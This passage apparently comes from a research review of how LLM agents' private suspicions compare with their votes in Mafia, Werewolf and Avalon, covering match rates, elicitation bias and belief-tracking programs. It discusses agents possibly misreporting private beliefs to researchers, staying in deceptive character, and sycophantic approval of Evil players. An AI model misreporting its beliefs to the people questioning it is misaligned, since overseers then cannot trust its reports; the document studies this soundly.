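In the Russian batch, the private rankings predicted 85.6% of 201 votes and the best public rule predicted 78.1%. The net difference of about 15 votes is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). With the public rule as the baseline instead of random choice, the corrected match rate falls from 0.82 to (0.856 − 0.781) ÷ (1 − 0.781) = 0.34. For GPT-4o-mini, the rankings beat the best rule by 3.5 percentage points, which gives a corrected rate of about 0.17. In the mixed batch, the most-accused rule predicted 58.8% of votes,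 and the ranking's advantage over it could easily be due to chance.

The rankings may still be sincere. An agent persuaded by the discussion will suspect the player whom everyone accuses and vote for that player. But an agent that repeats the prevailing opinion both privately and publicly would produce much the same figures. Only votes where the agent's top suspect differs from the player under most public pressure could distinguish the two, and these are a minority of the record. The match rate for those votes alone would be a better measure of private judgement than the 86.3% figure.

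### Consistent agents with poor beliefs

An agent can follow its beliefs closely and still be wrong about nearly everyone. Karpov and colleagues scored the role assessments of living non-Mafia agents in all three batches:

| | DeepSeek, Russian | DeepSeek, mixed | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games analysed | 30 | 10 | 74 |
| "Unknown" answers in the opening round | 91.6% | 75.1% | 97.6% |
| Mafia players correctly labelled in round 2 | 62.5% | 65.4% | 30.1% |
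| High-confidence guesses that were right | 61.4% | 57.7% | 49.0% |
| Mean stated confidence of those guesses | 89.6% | 85.6% | 86.5% |

GPT-4o-mini agents voted for their top suspects about as often as the DeepSeek agents in the Russian batch but recognised half as many of the Mafia. In the 100 games of the earlier version, they never identified a larger share of the Mafia than random labelling would have. A village of such agents needs more accurate beliefs, since making its votes follow its current beliefs more closely would help little.

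The DeepSeek agents got better at identifying Mafia players as their games went on. In the 32-game mixed batch, non-Mafia agents correctly labelled 5.4% of Mafia players in the opening round, 26.6% in round 1 and 60.9% in round 2. Some of this improvement would happen without better reasoning, because each elimination reveals a role and leaves fewer candidates, and the later figures come only from games that lasted that long and agents that survived. The program also showed agents their previous role assessment when it asked the next question, which may have made them commit to a guess regardless of the evidence.

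### When two private answers disagree

In the game described earlier, Gray voted against its own role labels, while Bailey ranked Gray as its top suspect but labelled it a Villager. Bailey's answers needn't be a mistake, because a ranking must put someone first even if the agent thinks each player is probably innocent. In the opening round of the Russian games, more than nine in ten role assessments were "Unknown", yet a ranking from the same moment could still have a single player at the top. A top suspect may therefore be anything from a near certainty to a guess. Most of the group agreed with Bailey's ranking. During the vote, Gray's average position in the private rankings was 0.96, where 1 is the most suspicious.

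Karpov and colleagues chose this game because it already featured in their public demonstration, so it can't show how common such conflicts are. The mixed batch gives a better idea, with 71.2% of 80 non-Mafia votes going to a player whom the voter had labelled as Mafia. Chance was 41.7%, higher than for the ranking because an agent can label several players as Mafia. Corrected for chance, the rate is 0.51, close to the 0.53 for the ranking, so for these villagers the choice of question made little difference on average, despite cases like Bailey's.

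Asking for a ranking rather than role labels made a large difference for Mafia agents. In the same batch, they voted for the player at the top of their own ranking in 70.0% of 30 votes, about as often as the villagers did. But they voted for a player they had labelled as Mafia in only 29.6% of 27 votes, compared with 25.2% expected by chance, because they would not vote for their partner. Their role labels apparently reflected what they knew. Their rankings look more like lists of players they wanted to remove, even though the question asked about suspicion.

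GPT-4o-mini showed the reverse pattern. Its Mafia agents voted for players they had labelled as Mafia 69.2% of the time, compared with 26.5% expected by chance (227 votes). They probably did not vote against their partners that often, so many of the players they labelled as Mafia were probably innocent. The agents either kept up their public story when asked privately or lost track of what they knew. In either case, the high agreement between labels and votes does not show that they acted on a true belief.

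### Expecting more suspicion than there is

An agent's vote may also depend on what it thinks the others believe about it. The social map can be used to check these beliefs. If Ana answers that Ben suspects her, the program looks up Ben's private assessment of Ana at the same point in the game. Ben counts as suspecting Ana if he guesses, with a confidence of at least 50, that she is Mafia, and as trusting her if he guesses any other role with at least that confidence. Anything else counts as neutral. The comparison leaves out pairs of Mafia teammates.

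In the Russian batch, agents predicted suspicion 2.63 times as often as the others reported it, across 5,301 pairs of answers. The ratio was 1.53 in the mixed batch and 1.62 for GPT-4o-mini. Agents in all three batches therefore overestimated how much the others suspected them, but the size of the error depends heavily on the choice of cut-off, which was 50 for these ratios. In the mixed batch, the ratio was 1.32 with a cut-off of 30 and 3.05 with a cut-off of 70. It rises because a higher cut-off reclassifies hesitant suspicions as neutral, which leaves fewer reports of suspicion to compare with the same number of predictions. The earlier version of the paper calls this result stable, but only the direction of the error is stable, not its size.

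The ratio compares totals, so it doesn't show whether an agent knew who suspected it. An agent that predicted that Ben and Carol suspected it, when only Dan did, would have a ratio of 2 and be wrong about all three. Both totals also come from self-reports, which the game engine can't verify.

Innocent agents in the mixed batch overestimated the suspicion against them more than Mafia agents did, even though the Mafia have something to hide. The innocent ratio was 1.84, while the Mafia ratio was 1.08 and could have been exactly 1. The difference was smaller with GPT-4o-mini, whose Mafia agents had a ratio of 1.36. An innocent agent that expects too much suspicion will exaggerate the risk of an unpopular vote or accusation, and may follow the majority to avoid blame it would never have received. One test would be to check in the logs whether villagers who predicted more suspicion were also more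 likely to vote for someone other than their top suspect.

### Replaying a decision

The rankings and the match rate cannot show whether a different vote would have changed the game. To explore that, Karpov and colleagues applied the replay tool described earlier to 11 saved decisions from five games, eight in a "guided" set and three in a "random" set. They ran 20 continuations for each decision, 220 in total. All 11 continuations that used the original words ended in a Mafia win.

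A village win among the replacements could be luck rather than an improvement, because each utterance had only one continuation and a language model rarely plays the same way twice. Suppose the village had a 15% chance of winning from each of these points, whatever the agent said. It would still lose all 11 original continuations about one time in six. We would also expect it to win a few of the 19 replacements by chance, and those wins wouldn't mean that the agent had said the wrong thing.

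More continuations would reduce the noise but would not isolate the effect of the vote, because the wording changes along with the target. A cleaner experiment would change only the name in the sentence and play many games from each version. Even then, a reason that fits Bailey may sound absurd when applied to Logan. Changing only the recorded vote is also a problem, because the other agents would see a vote that contradicts what the player said.

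Karpov and colleagues propose running repeated continuations for each change as a next step. In the earlier version of the paper, they tried this on a small scale with the game in which Gray left, running five continuations per condition, and found no statistically significant differences. With so few games, they could have detected only a very large effect.

### Votes without a private question

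Other researchers have collected parts of the same record. For instance, one could compare the practice votes in Werewolf Arena with the real ones. *TriEx* (2026) compares what agents say, believe and do in strategic games with hidden information, and finds systematic mismatches between the three. That class of games is wider than Mafia and its relatives, and the finding is more about whether mismatches exist than how often a vote departs from a suspicion.

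Votes have a different meaning in Avalon, another social deduction game. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with four Good players and two Evil ones. In each round, a player proposes a party to go on a quest, and everyone votes on whether to approve it. If they approve it, the party's members vote in secret on whether the quest succeeds, and a single vote for failure makes it fail. Good wins after three successful quests, and Evil wins after three failed ones.

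Rahimirad and colleagues treated each vote on a party as a prediction of whether the party contained an Evil player, and scored the predictions against the true roles. They did this for several kinds of language-model agent and for human players. The method doesn't require asking agents privately about their suspicions, but it assumes that an agent votes for a party only if it believes every member is Good.

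That assumption can fail even for an agent that follows its beliefs exactly. The researchers' own agent, GRAIL, keeps its estimates of the roles in a separate probability model and approves a party only if each member is more likely to be Good than Evil. Before there is any evidence, a Good player applying that rule with exact probabilities would approve any party, because each of the five other players is Evil with probability 2/5. Yet if the party consists of two of those five, the chance that both are Good is 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, so the player would approve a party that it thinks has a 70% chance of containing an Evil player. To measure a belief–action gap in Avalon, a researcher would have to ask about the whole party as well as each member, and know how much risk the agent was willing to accept.

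When language models made their own decisions as Good players in these games, a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters won less often than one with 70 billion. Rahimirad and colleagues read the chat messages and found that the larger model's agents gave in to Evil players who asked to join the party. They attributed this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what others want. If we treat each vote as a prediction, these agents misjudged who was Evil, but they may have suspected the player and approved the party anyway. Privately asking each agent how likely the player was to be Evil could show whether it was fooled or voted yes despite its suspicion.

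## What can distort the private answers

A private question can show whether an agent was fooled or voted against its own suspicion only if the answer accurately reflects what the agent thought at the time. A distorted answer can create a false gap between belief and vote or hide a real one. Asking the question may also change the course of the game.

### Asking can change how agents play

Asking people what they expect others to do can change how they play. *Thinking like a game theorist* (Croson, 2000) used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The pot grows and is split equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. Players who were asked to predict the others' contributions gave less than players who were not asked. Perhaps the question made them think harder about the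 others' choices and their own best reply.

Asking about beliefs doesn't reliably alter behaviour. *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, Wilcox and Feltovich's comment on Croson's paper, reports a similar experiment in which the effect did not appear. The two experiments differed in small ways, but Wilcox and Feltovich were not fully satisfied by any explanation based on those differences. They concluded that it may be hard to predict when the effect will occur.

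Something similar could happen to a language-model agent if the question and answer stay in its history. Karpov and colleagues prevent that by questioning copies of the conversation, so any remaining influence would have to come through the software. The company that hosts a model might handle the extra traffic in ways researchers can't observe, and on a local machine the extra calls may change how the computer schedules its work. In the 32-game mixed batch, each game needed 27 calls for its moves, and the questions added about 631 more.

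Karpov and colleagues checked for such effects with a randomised comparison of games with and without questions. Mafia won 84 of 120 games with questions (70.0%) and 89 of 120 without (74.2%), a difference of −4.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −15.3 to +7.1. This is no evidence that the questions changed the results, but it is only weak evidence that they didn't, because if Mafia wins 74% of games without questions, its true win rate with them could be anywhere from about 59% to 81%. For comparison, the substantially revised rules in Game Arena moved the village's win rate by 16.7 points, not much more than the largest fall within this interval. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take roughly 1,700 games in each group.

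Win rates can also miss a change in play. Questions might make villagers bolder and Mafia players more careful, and the two effects could cancel out. Comparing public behaviour in games with and without questions would be more informative, for example how many accusations agents make and how often they vote for the player whom others have accused most. The match rate can't be compared this way, because the games without questions contain no private answers. Since MafiaScope keeps its questions out of the game, a large difference would most likely point to a fault in the program. The human experiments are a more relevant warning for designs that leave the answers in the agent's history.

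Paying for accurate answers can also distort them. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, examined experiments in which people earn money both from their decisions and from stating accurate beliefs. Someone who will earn more if a partner cooperates can hedge by stating that the partner won't, and so earn something either way. The study found that hedging was a major problem only when the opportunity was very prominent. When the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong, many people hedged, and some changed their own play because they expected others to hedge.

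Language-model agents don't earn money, but a prompt that promises points for both correct guesses and winning could give them a similar reason to misreport their beliefs. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the guesses without telling the agents.

### The same question asked twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can name different top suspects after reading the same conversation. When Karpov and colleagues repeated their question at nine saved points, 42 of 90 pairs of answers disagreed (47%). None of the 20 pairs from the two points during a vote disagreed, so the rate at the other seven points was 42 of 70 (60%).

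This casts doubt on many apparent changes of mind. The earlier version of the paper tracked each agent's top suspect from one question to the next in the mixed batch. Excluding changes forced by a death, the suspect changed in 48.7% of 2,583 cases, and about half of the changes went back to someone the agent had previously dropped. Karpov and colleagues described the agents as circling rather than converging. But if 47% of answers differ when nobody has said anything new, random variation could produce most of that movement. Nine saved points are too few for an exact comparison, but the two figures are close, which is a good reason not to read each change as a response to the last speech.

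The same goes for accusations made mid-discussion. With 60% disagreement between repeated answers, a single accusation against someone other than the agent's top suspect is very weak evidence that the agent deliberately went against its private belief.

Mismatches look easier to interpret as decisions when agents vote, because the repeated private answers during voting all agreed. However, those answers came from only two saved points, which is too few to rely on. An agent that names its usual suspect 74% of the time would still give five identical answers at both points about one time in 20, so the test can't confidently rule out an agent this unstable. If that agent always voted for its usual suspect, its vote would differ from a single private answer 26% of the time. In the 30 Russian games, only 28 of 204 votes (13.7%) differed from the voter's private ranking, so random variation could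 account for the whole gap even if no votes were strategic.

An agent's vote can also change if it votes again. In *Deciphering Digital Detectives*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023) had agents running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, play Jubensha, a Chinese murder-mystery game in which players question one another about a killing and then vote on who did it. For this reason, they had each agent vote ten times, with no memory of its earlier votes. Repeating both the private question and the vote at many more than two saved points would show how often the private answer and the vote disagree by chance.

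### Earlier answers and late speeches

An agent that can see its previous answer may stick to it even when the evidence has changed, which is called anchoring. Karpov and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their role assessments and compare it to a ratchet, because each answer can make the agent more committed.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately showed models their earlier answers. They gave each model the accusation together with its own earlier ratings of the accuser and the accused, so that it would concentrate on the accusation, since the rest of the conversation was the same. They warn that seeing the earlier ratings may anchor the answer. The alternative is to ask for the beliefs before and after the accusation independently, but then the model may reassess the entire conversation, and the difference between its answers will reflect that as well as the accusation. The difference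 will also include the random variation between any two answers. They leave a comparison of the two methods to future work.

Anchoring would tend to make the shifts too small, but asking a model how far its belief has shifted could make them too large by implying that it ought to have shifted. Zero, meaning no change, was the most common answer in every size group, at 33% to 45% of reported shifts. This is somewhat reassuring, but we can't tell from it how large the shifts would have been without the earlier ratings in view.

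Even with this uncertainty, the results show how quickly a private answer can go out of date. The average shifts in belief about the accused player were as follows, with positive numbers meaning more suspicion:

| Message | 40 open-weight configurations | Six closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Villager voices a suspicion | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Villager accuses directly | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Wolf voices a suspicion | 0.30 | −0.10 |
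| Wolf accuses directly | 0.74 | −0.13 |

Before the accusation, open-weight models with more than 10 billion parameters rated true wolves about 1.3 levels more suspicious than true villagers. For the smallest models, the difference was 0.80. A single direct accusation from a villager could therefore shift suspicion of its target by nearly as much as the gap between wolves and villagers that had built up over the whole earlier conversation. The comparison is rough, because a reported shift of one level may not equal a one-level difference between two ratings.

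Suppose a villager privately suspects Ana most, but votes for Ben after a player it trusts accuses him. If the researcher recorded the villager's suspicions before the accusation, the vote will count as a mismatch, even though the villager voted for the player it now suspects most. A wolf can cause the same error by accusing someone late in the discussion. When the open-weight models trusted the accuser, suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if it was a wolf. The closed models were better at discounting wolves overall, but a wolf they trusted still raised suspicion of its target by 0.81, so the timing of the question still matters with newer models.

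An agent may change its mind between its private answer and its vote, so it is best to ask immediately before the vote, as Karpov and colleagues do. Researchers who can't ask that often can at least record how many messages came between the answer and the vote. If mismatches become more common as that number rises, some of them are probably changes of mind.

Asking agents whom they suspect after the vote distorts their answers more than asking too early. In the mixed batch, villagers' votes matched their most recent ranking from before the vote 64.9% of the time, but rankings from after the vote put the chosen player first 95.1% of the time. The vote was by then part of the conversation each agent was reading, and Karpov and colleagues conclude that agents' own actions influence their later reports. The other players' votes may also have persuaded some of them. Either way, researchers who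 asked only after each vote would find almost no gap between belief and action, and would be wrong to conclude that the agents had voted sincerely.

### Staying in character

A game prompt tells a model to act as a player, and the model is asked the private question while it is playing that role. In MafiaScope, the prompt also gives every agent a personality, described by scores on the Big Five personality traits. The model may answer as it thinks this character would. A model playing a Mafia character, for example, might hide its partner's role even when no other player can see the answer.

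The evidence for this is indirect. GPT-4o-mini's Mafia agents may have kept up their public story when they labelled players in private, or they may have lost track of their roles. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking only the village side's viewpoint, so their results can't help decide between these explanations.

Unstable answers are not a dependable sign of invented suspicions, at least in these games. An agent that is making up its suspicions may give less consistent answers, and in the first Russian batch Mafia agents' suspicion scores did shift more from one question to the next than villagers' scores. The averages were 0.197 for Mafia and 0.146 for villagers, on a measure that is zero when the scores stay the same. But in the mixed batch the averages were 0.312 and 0.294, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

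A game's rules can allow one side to lie to the researcher. Throughout the game, the rules that Wu and colleagues gave their agents allow only the murderer to lie. Civilians must answer honestly when other players or the host question them. If a researcher asked these agents a private question as the host, the civilians would have to tell the truth but the murderer would not. Any difference between the two sides' answers might then reflect the rules rather than the agents' beliefs.

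Mafia agents' private answers are easy to check because the prompt tells them who their partner is. A researcher could ask an agent to name its partner, then ask it to label every player's role. An agent that names its partner correctly but then labels that partner a Villager still has the information, and is probably repeating the false story it tells in the game. An agent that gets both answers wrong may have lost the information, although it could also be lying both times.

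The next step would be to change who is asking. The same question could come from another player, from the host, or from a researcher outside the game who explains that the answer can't affect the result. If a Mafia agent names its partner only to the outsider, its other answers were part of the performance. The same test would be useful for villagers, who may also feel bound by what they have said in public. An agent that has spent two rounds defending Ben may go on defending him in private. There is no correct answer in a villager's prompt to compare with its stated suspicion, so the only warning would be an answer that changes with the questioner. (Readings of a model's activations offer another comparison, but they have problems of their own.)

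### Wording, answer format and missing answers

In an early version of MafiaScope, the question asking agents who suspected them included the sentence "if you suspect someone, they may sense it". This could have made agents expect more suspicion, and they did predict it more often than the others reported it. Karpov and colleagues tested the sentence's effect with two sets of five Russian games that differed only in whether it was included. Agents predicted suspicion 1.58 times as often as it occurred when the sentence was included, and 1.48 times as often when it was not.

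The sentence didn't create the effect, but it may have added to it, since each set had only five games and the confidence intervals overlapped. Testing both wordings on copies of the same saved conversations would have been more precise, because separate games differ in many other ways. The copies are discarded afterwards, so a researcher can try any number of wordings at one point without affecting the game.

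The form of the answer also matters, as Bailey's conflicting ranking and role label showed. A scale can look precise but carry little information. In the mixed batch, villagers' role guesses were right 43.0% of the time at stated confidences between 40 and 59, and 46.0% of the time between 60 and 79. Treating confidences of 50 and 70 as probabilities would make one guess look clearly more likely than the other, although the two were about equally reliable. A suspicion shortfall calculated from such numbers would look much larger than it should.

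Some answers are missing from the data. In the first Russian batch, a 400-token limit cut off 73% of the role assessments. A repair program kept only the complete part of each answer, so if agents tended to list the players in the same order, assessments of the same players would have been lost each time. Raising the limit to 960 tokens solved this, but in the mixed batch the program could read answers to only 13,815 of 20,199 questions (68%). Ten of the 32 games lost almost no answers, and their main results fell within the margins of error for the full batch. The averages are therefore probably sound, but they don't help interpret a particular vote whose answer is missing.

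The requirement for a complete ranking with a single top suspect excludes more votes. In the mixed batch, Karpov and colleagues could compare 80 villager votes with role labels but only 74 with a ranking, so at least six of the 80 had no usable ranking. Adding six mismatches would lower the match rate from 64.9% to 60.0%, and adding six matches would raise it to 67.5%. This range is too narrow to change the overall picture, but with more exclusions it might be wide enough to do so. A study should therefore report how many votes it excluded and what the match rate would be if all or none of them had matched.

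Yang and colleagues lost far fewer answers. Their software allowed each model to return only one of the seven levels on the scale, and it repeated any request that failed. Thirty-five of the 40 configurations completed at least 99% of their answers. Most of the missing answers came from models whose reasoning ran past the length limit or whose output didn't fit the required format.

Under this approach, a model with no idea about a player may choose 0, which is also the right answer for a model that has found strong evidence on both sides. Repeating failed requests may also favour shorter chains of reasoning, because longer ones are more likely to hit the length limit and fail. If the hardest cases need the longest reasoning, the surviving answers will come disproportionately from easy cases or hasty attempts. A record of the failed attempts and the messages that caused them would make it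 possible to check for this.

### Prompts that tell villagers how to vote

The prompt can affect how closely agents' votes match their beliefs. If it tells villagers to vote for whoever they believe is guilty, a high match rate mostly shows that they followed the instruction, not how they would vote if left to pursue their side's aim. In the earlier five-player example, a villager following this instruction would vote for A even though a vote for B is more likely to remove the Mafia member.

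The Jubensha rules of Wu and colleagues come close to such an instruction. They give each player one vote, "which they can cast for the player they think is the murderer". The word "can" allows other choices, but the rules suggest no other basis for voting. The final vote is also anonymous, which removes most of the risk of drawing suspicion. A civilian therefore has little reason to vote for anyone other than its top suspect, so we can't tell from the results whether it would do so in an open ballot.

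The design suited Wu and colleagues' aim of measuring how well agents gathered information and identified the murderer. They measured identification accuracy as the share of all votes that went to the murderer. This treats votes as beliefs, which works reasonably well for civilians but badly for the murderer, who knows the answer and whom the rules discourage from voting for themselves. In a four-player game where every civilian identifies the murderer and the murderer votes for someone else, the accuracy is only 75%, even though nobody has made a mistake.

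By contrast, when Yang and colleagues generated games in 2026, they gave their agents the rules and the events each could observe, then had them choose a legal action without any advice on strategy. The agents may still have learned a fixed idea of how villagers ought to vote from descriptions of Werewolf in their training data, but the prompt did not supply one.

A researcher could test how much the wording matters by rerunning the same saved vote with three versions of the prompt. The first would state only how each side wins, the second would tell villagers to vote for their top suspect, and the third would tell them to cast the vote that gives their side the best chance of winning. The test should use votes like the one in the five-player example, because in most positions the top suspect is also the best target and all three prompts would produce the same vote.

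## Comparing actions with a belief computed by rules

A program can estimate an agent's suspicions from the events of a game without questioning the agent, so awkward wording, role-play and missing answers can't distort the result. But the agent may not have those suspicions. Gao and colleagues used this approach in 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf, with the same DeepSeek model in every seat and a separate table of role probabilities for each agent.

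### How the program updates a suspicion

An agent's table gives every other player a probability for each role, since a single event can support two readings. When someone claims to be the seer, the program can raise both the chance that the claim is true and the chance that the speaker is a wolf posing as the seer. It works from a structured record of claims, check results, votes and deaths rather than the full conversation. For each event, it calculates:

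change in log-odds = evidence weight × direction × credibility of the source

The odds of something with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The program adds the change to the old log-odds and converts the total back into a probability. This lets pieces of evidence add up while each probability stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose a villager's table gives Ben a 0.30 probability of being a wolf, which is −0.85 in log-odds. Ana then announces that she is the seer and that Ben is a wolf. If the evidence weight is 1.5, the direction is +1 and Ana's credibility is 0.8, multiplying them gives an increase of 1.2 in log-odds. This brings Ben's log-odds to 0.35 and his probability to 0.59. If the table lists Ana as doubtful, with a credibility of 0.2, the increase is only 0.3 and Ben's probability rises to 0.37.

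The numbers in this example are invented. Gao and colleagues chose the numbers for their method by hand and said they would publish them with the code. They describe the method as a heuristic inspired by Bayesian reasoning and don't claim that its probabilities are well calibrated.

An agent can reasonably interpret an accusation differently from the formula. The formula gives less weight to an accusation from a distrusted player, but never counts it in the target's favour unless credibility can fall below zero. The closed models that Yang and colleagues tested became slightly less suspicious of players whom wolves had accused. If the program's top suspect is Ben, but a villager clears him because it thinks his accuser, Ana, is lying, the villager's vote will differ from the program's choice even though it follows the villager's own belief exactly.

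### Hidden beliefs and beliefs in the prompt

The program can show its table only to the researchers, or it can add a summary to the agent's prompt, such as a list of the leading suspects. If it adds a summary, the prompt also includes an instruction to treat it as a subjective signal rather than the truth, and the model still chooses the action.

What a match means depends on which version the researchers use. If the agent never saw the table, a match means that it and the program arrived at the same suspect separately. If the agent did see it, the agent may simply have taken the suggestion. Gao and colleagues report match rates only for games in which at least one side saw the beliefs:

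| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Actions matching the top suspect | Top suspect really a wolf | Village win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | not reported | not reported | 20.5% |
| Both sides | 200 | 20.7% | 68.6% | 39.0% |
| Village side only | 150 | 37.0% | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| Wolf side only | 150 | 9.2% | 89.9% | 31.3% |

The match rates therefore don't measure how close the agents' unaided suspicions were to the program's. The figure missing from the first row would be the most useful for that.

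### Which actions the match rate counts

An action counts as a match only if its target is the program's first choice. Gao and colleagues define the denominator loosely, as relevant decisions, especially daytime votes and high-risk role actions. They don't report the number of these decisions or give separate results for votes. In games where both sides saw the beliefs, unusable replies are unlikely to explain the low match rates, because the fallback program chose only 28 of 11,724 actions.

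Agents may have had good reason to target someone else in some of these actions. For example, a seer gains little from checking a player it is already nearly sure about, so counting such checks would record a sensible choice as a failure to follow the belief.

The paper gives no chance baseline for matches either. The chance level it mentions, about 37.5%, is for picking any of three wolves among eight other players. A random choice would pick one particular player less often, 12.5% of the time with eight possible targets and 25% with four. The overall rate of 20.7% may therefore be somewhat better than chance or no better. The villagers' 37.0% is above chance unless only two targets remain.

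Calculating the chance rate from the targets available at each decision would settle this. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) does this for a different question, how often village-side agents vote for a real wolf. In its six-player Werewolf games, GPT-5-mini's village-side agents did so in 77% of votes, compared with 39% for random voting. Gao and colleagues list a similar calculation for each side separately as future work.

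### Why the wolves rarely match

The program can fix a wolf's knowledge of its teammates in that wolf's belief table, so that public events don't change it and the most certain "suspects" are those teammates. Normal play will then score close to zero, as it does for Mafia players who answer honestly. Counting the choice of a victim at night will lower the score further.

The wolves' match rate of 9.2% is about what ordinary play would produce. He and colleagues found that wolves voted for a living partner between 0% and 13% of the time when played by the six highest-rated of their ten models. The lowest-rated model, Qwen3-1.7B, had the highest rate, at 36%. The comparison is approximate because their games had two wolves instead of three and the figures cover only votes, but we need not suppose that the wolves in the DeepSeek games were ignoring useful advice.

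Some of the 9.2% may not be votes against teammates. In the wolf-only condition, the program's first choice was a wolf in 89.9% of decisions, and at least one of its first two choices was a wolf in the same share. The other 10.1% could be decisions by a last surviving wolf, which has no living teammate to rank first and could match its table by attacking a villager.

The overall match rate seems to be a blend of the two sides' rates. When both sides saw the beliefs, the top suspect was a real wolf 68.6% of the time, about midway between the figures for the one-sided conditions, which suggests that wolves made roughly half of the decisions counted. An equal mix of the two sides' match rates, 37.0% and 9.2%, gives 23.1%, close to the observed 20.7%. Much of the apparent failure to use the belief may therefore come from asking wolves to follow a ranking that is no use to them. The same tables'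 estimates of who the seer, witch and hunter are would be a fairer test.

The villagers' figure is more informative, but the advice they received was weak. When only the village side saw the beliefs, the program's average wolf probability was just 0.043 higher for real wolves than for everyone else. Its top suspect was a wolf about half the time. A villager who voted for someone other than the top suspect was often choosing between players whom the program rated almost equally likely to be wolves.

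### More village wins, for unclear reasons

Gao and colleagues ran 200 pairs of games, with both games in a pair starting from the same random seed. The village won 41 games when nobody saw the beliefs and 78 when both sides did. In 58 pairs the village won only when the beliefs were shown, and in 21 it won only when they were hidden, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Even so, they don't attribute the gain to the content of the beliefs. If better information about the wolves explained the gain, giving the beliefs to the village side alone should have produced most of it. Doing so raised the village's win rate by only 4.8 points, compared with 18.5 when both sides saw the beliefs. Giving the beliefs only to the wolves raised the village's win rate more, by 10.8 points.

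The village won 38 of 150 games in one of the one-sided conditions and 47 of 150 in the other, a difference that could easily be luck. The gap between the village-only condition and the one in which both sides saw the beliefs is harder to dismiss. The village's improvement seems to have depended partly on what the wolves saw, perhaps because the extra text made them play worse.

The baseline prompt may also exaggerate the benefit of giving agents beliefs. For the games without beliefs, Gao and colleagues removed the beliefs but kept the rest of a prompt built around them. An agent that reads instructions about missing information might play worse than one whose prompt never mentioned it. To test this, Gao and colleagues propose adding one condition with a prompt written from the start without beliefs, and another with the current prompt but the beliefs shuffled between players. If shuffled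 beliefs raised the village's win rate as much as unshuffled ones, the content of the beliefs could not be the cause of the improvement.

*FinPersona-Bench* (2026), which tests whether simulated financial agents keep to an assigned mandate, shows why this kind of control is worth running. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeatedly inserting an irrelevant disclaimer caused a small but detectable change in behaviour (p = 0.041, with five runs per condition). Inserting text about the mandate had an effect about ten times as large, so the content mattered far more than the presence of extra text. The ratio may be different in Werewolf.

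The witch's use of poison suggests that the beliefs influenced decisions without producing matches. Without the beliefs, she used it in 29 of the 200 games and hit a village-side player 22 times. With them, she used it in 11 games and hit a village-side player four times. She poisoned seven wolves in each condition, so the whole difference was 18 fewer mistakes. The match rate would miss this effect, because a decision not to poison anyone has no target to compare with the top suspect. But even if each avoided mistake had turned a loss into a win, that would account for less than half of the 37 extra victories.

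### Telling agents to follow the program

Gao and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better if they followed the program more often. In 80 games, the prompt encouraged agents to follow the program's top recommendation when the program was confident enough. Another 80 games, with the same seeds, used a more forceful version of the prompt. With the stronger prompt, the match rate rose from 25.0% to 28.0%, but the village won 29 games instead of 33, a difference well within the range of chance.

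The three-point rise in the match rate is weak evidence that the stronger instruction had any effect. Gao and colleagues repeated the condition in which both sides saw the beliefs, using the same instructions but running up to 32 games at once instead of four. The match rate was nearly eight points higher in the repeat, at 28.4% instead of 20.7%, and the village won 30% of 100 games instead of 39%.

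They attribute the failure to beliefs that were often too flat to follow. When the leading suspects have almost equal probabilities, ordering the agent to choose the most probable one makes it act more certain than the evidence allows. This explanation is plausible for the villagers. For the wolves, obeying the order could mean voting against their own side, so a match rate that pools villagers and wolves is a poor target for improvement in any case.

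Letting a program decide can work when its estimates are good. Rahimirad and colleagues did this with GRAIL, their Avalon agent. Its probability model accounts for the fixed number of Evil players and has a component trained on more than 100,000 recorded games. A language model reads the chat and judges only whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. Teams of GRAIL agents won 75% of their games as the Good side, compared with 43% for ReCon, an existing agent that used the same language model, GPT-4.1.

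GRAIL differs from ReCon in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the benefit of following the program. The comparison also can't show a gap between what GRAIL's language model believes and how it acts, because that model doesn't vote.

### Why 21% and 86% can both be right

In MafiaScope's Russian games, Karpov and colleagues found 86.3% agreement between non-Mafia agents' votes and those agents' own private rankings. The 20.7% here measures agreement with a program's ranking instead, and it includes wolves and actions other than votes.

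The closest available comparison is between 86.3% and the 37.0% for villagers who saw the program's beliefs. The same agent could produce both figures. If a villager's own top suspect matched the program's in 40% of votes, and the villager voted for its own suspect 86% of the time, its votes would match the program's suspect in about 34% of cases (0.40 × 0.86), plus a few in which it voted for someone other than its own suspect and happened to choose the program's. Nearly all of its disagreement with the program would come from having different suspicions rather than from failing to act on them.

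A program can also predict votes well if its rules are designed to, as the simple rules based on the public transcript did in the same Russian games. Picking the player whom the others have accused most predicts votes well when a village votes against an innocent player, because those votes tend to follow the accusations. A program designed to find wolves should name someone else in that situation, so its more accurate belief will lower its match rate.

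Neither study recorded both kinds of belief, so the 40% overlap remains a guess. Researchers could measure it by keeping the program's table hidden, privately asking each villager for its top suspect just before the vote, and then recording the vote. If a villager names Ben and votes for him, but the program's top suspect is Ana, the villager's assessment of the evidence differs from the program's. If Ana is the top suspect for both and the villager still votes for Ben, it has acted against its reported suspicion, and its incentives are the natural explanation to examine first.

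## Whether the gap changes with role and payoff

If incentives make a villager vote against its own suspicions, then changing the incentives should change its vote but not its suspicions. The cleanest test would run one model from the same saved point in a game twice, changing only the agent's role, its payoff for each outcome, or whether the other players can see its vote. A researcher would ask the agent the same private question in both versions and compare the gaps between its answer and its vote.

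Turning a villager into a wolf changes its payoff, but also tells it who the other wolf is, so its beliefs change too. A better test would keep the villager's role and information but tell it that it now wins if the wolves win. Its top suspect should stay the same because the evidence hasn't changed, but it should stop voting for that player. If its private answer also changes, the new payoff has altered either how it interprets the conversation or how accurately it reports its beliefs.

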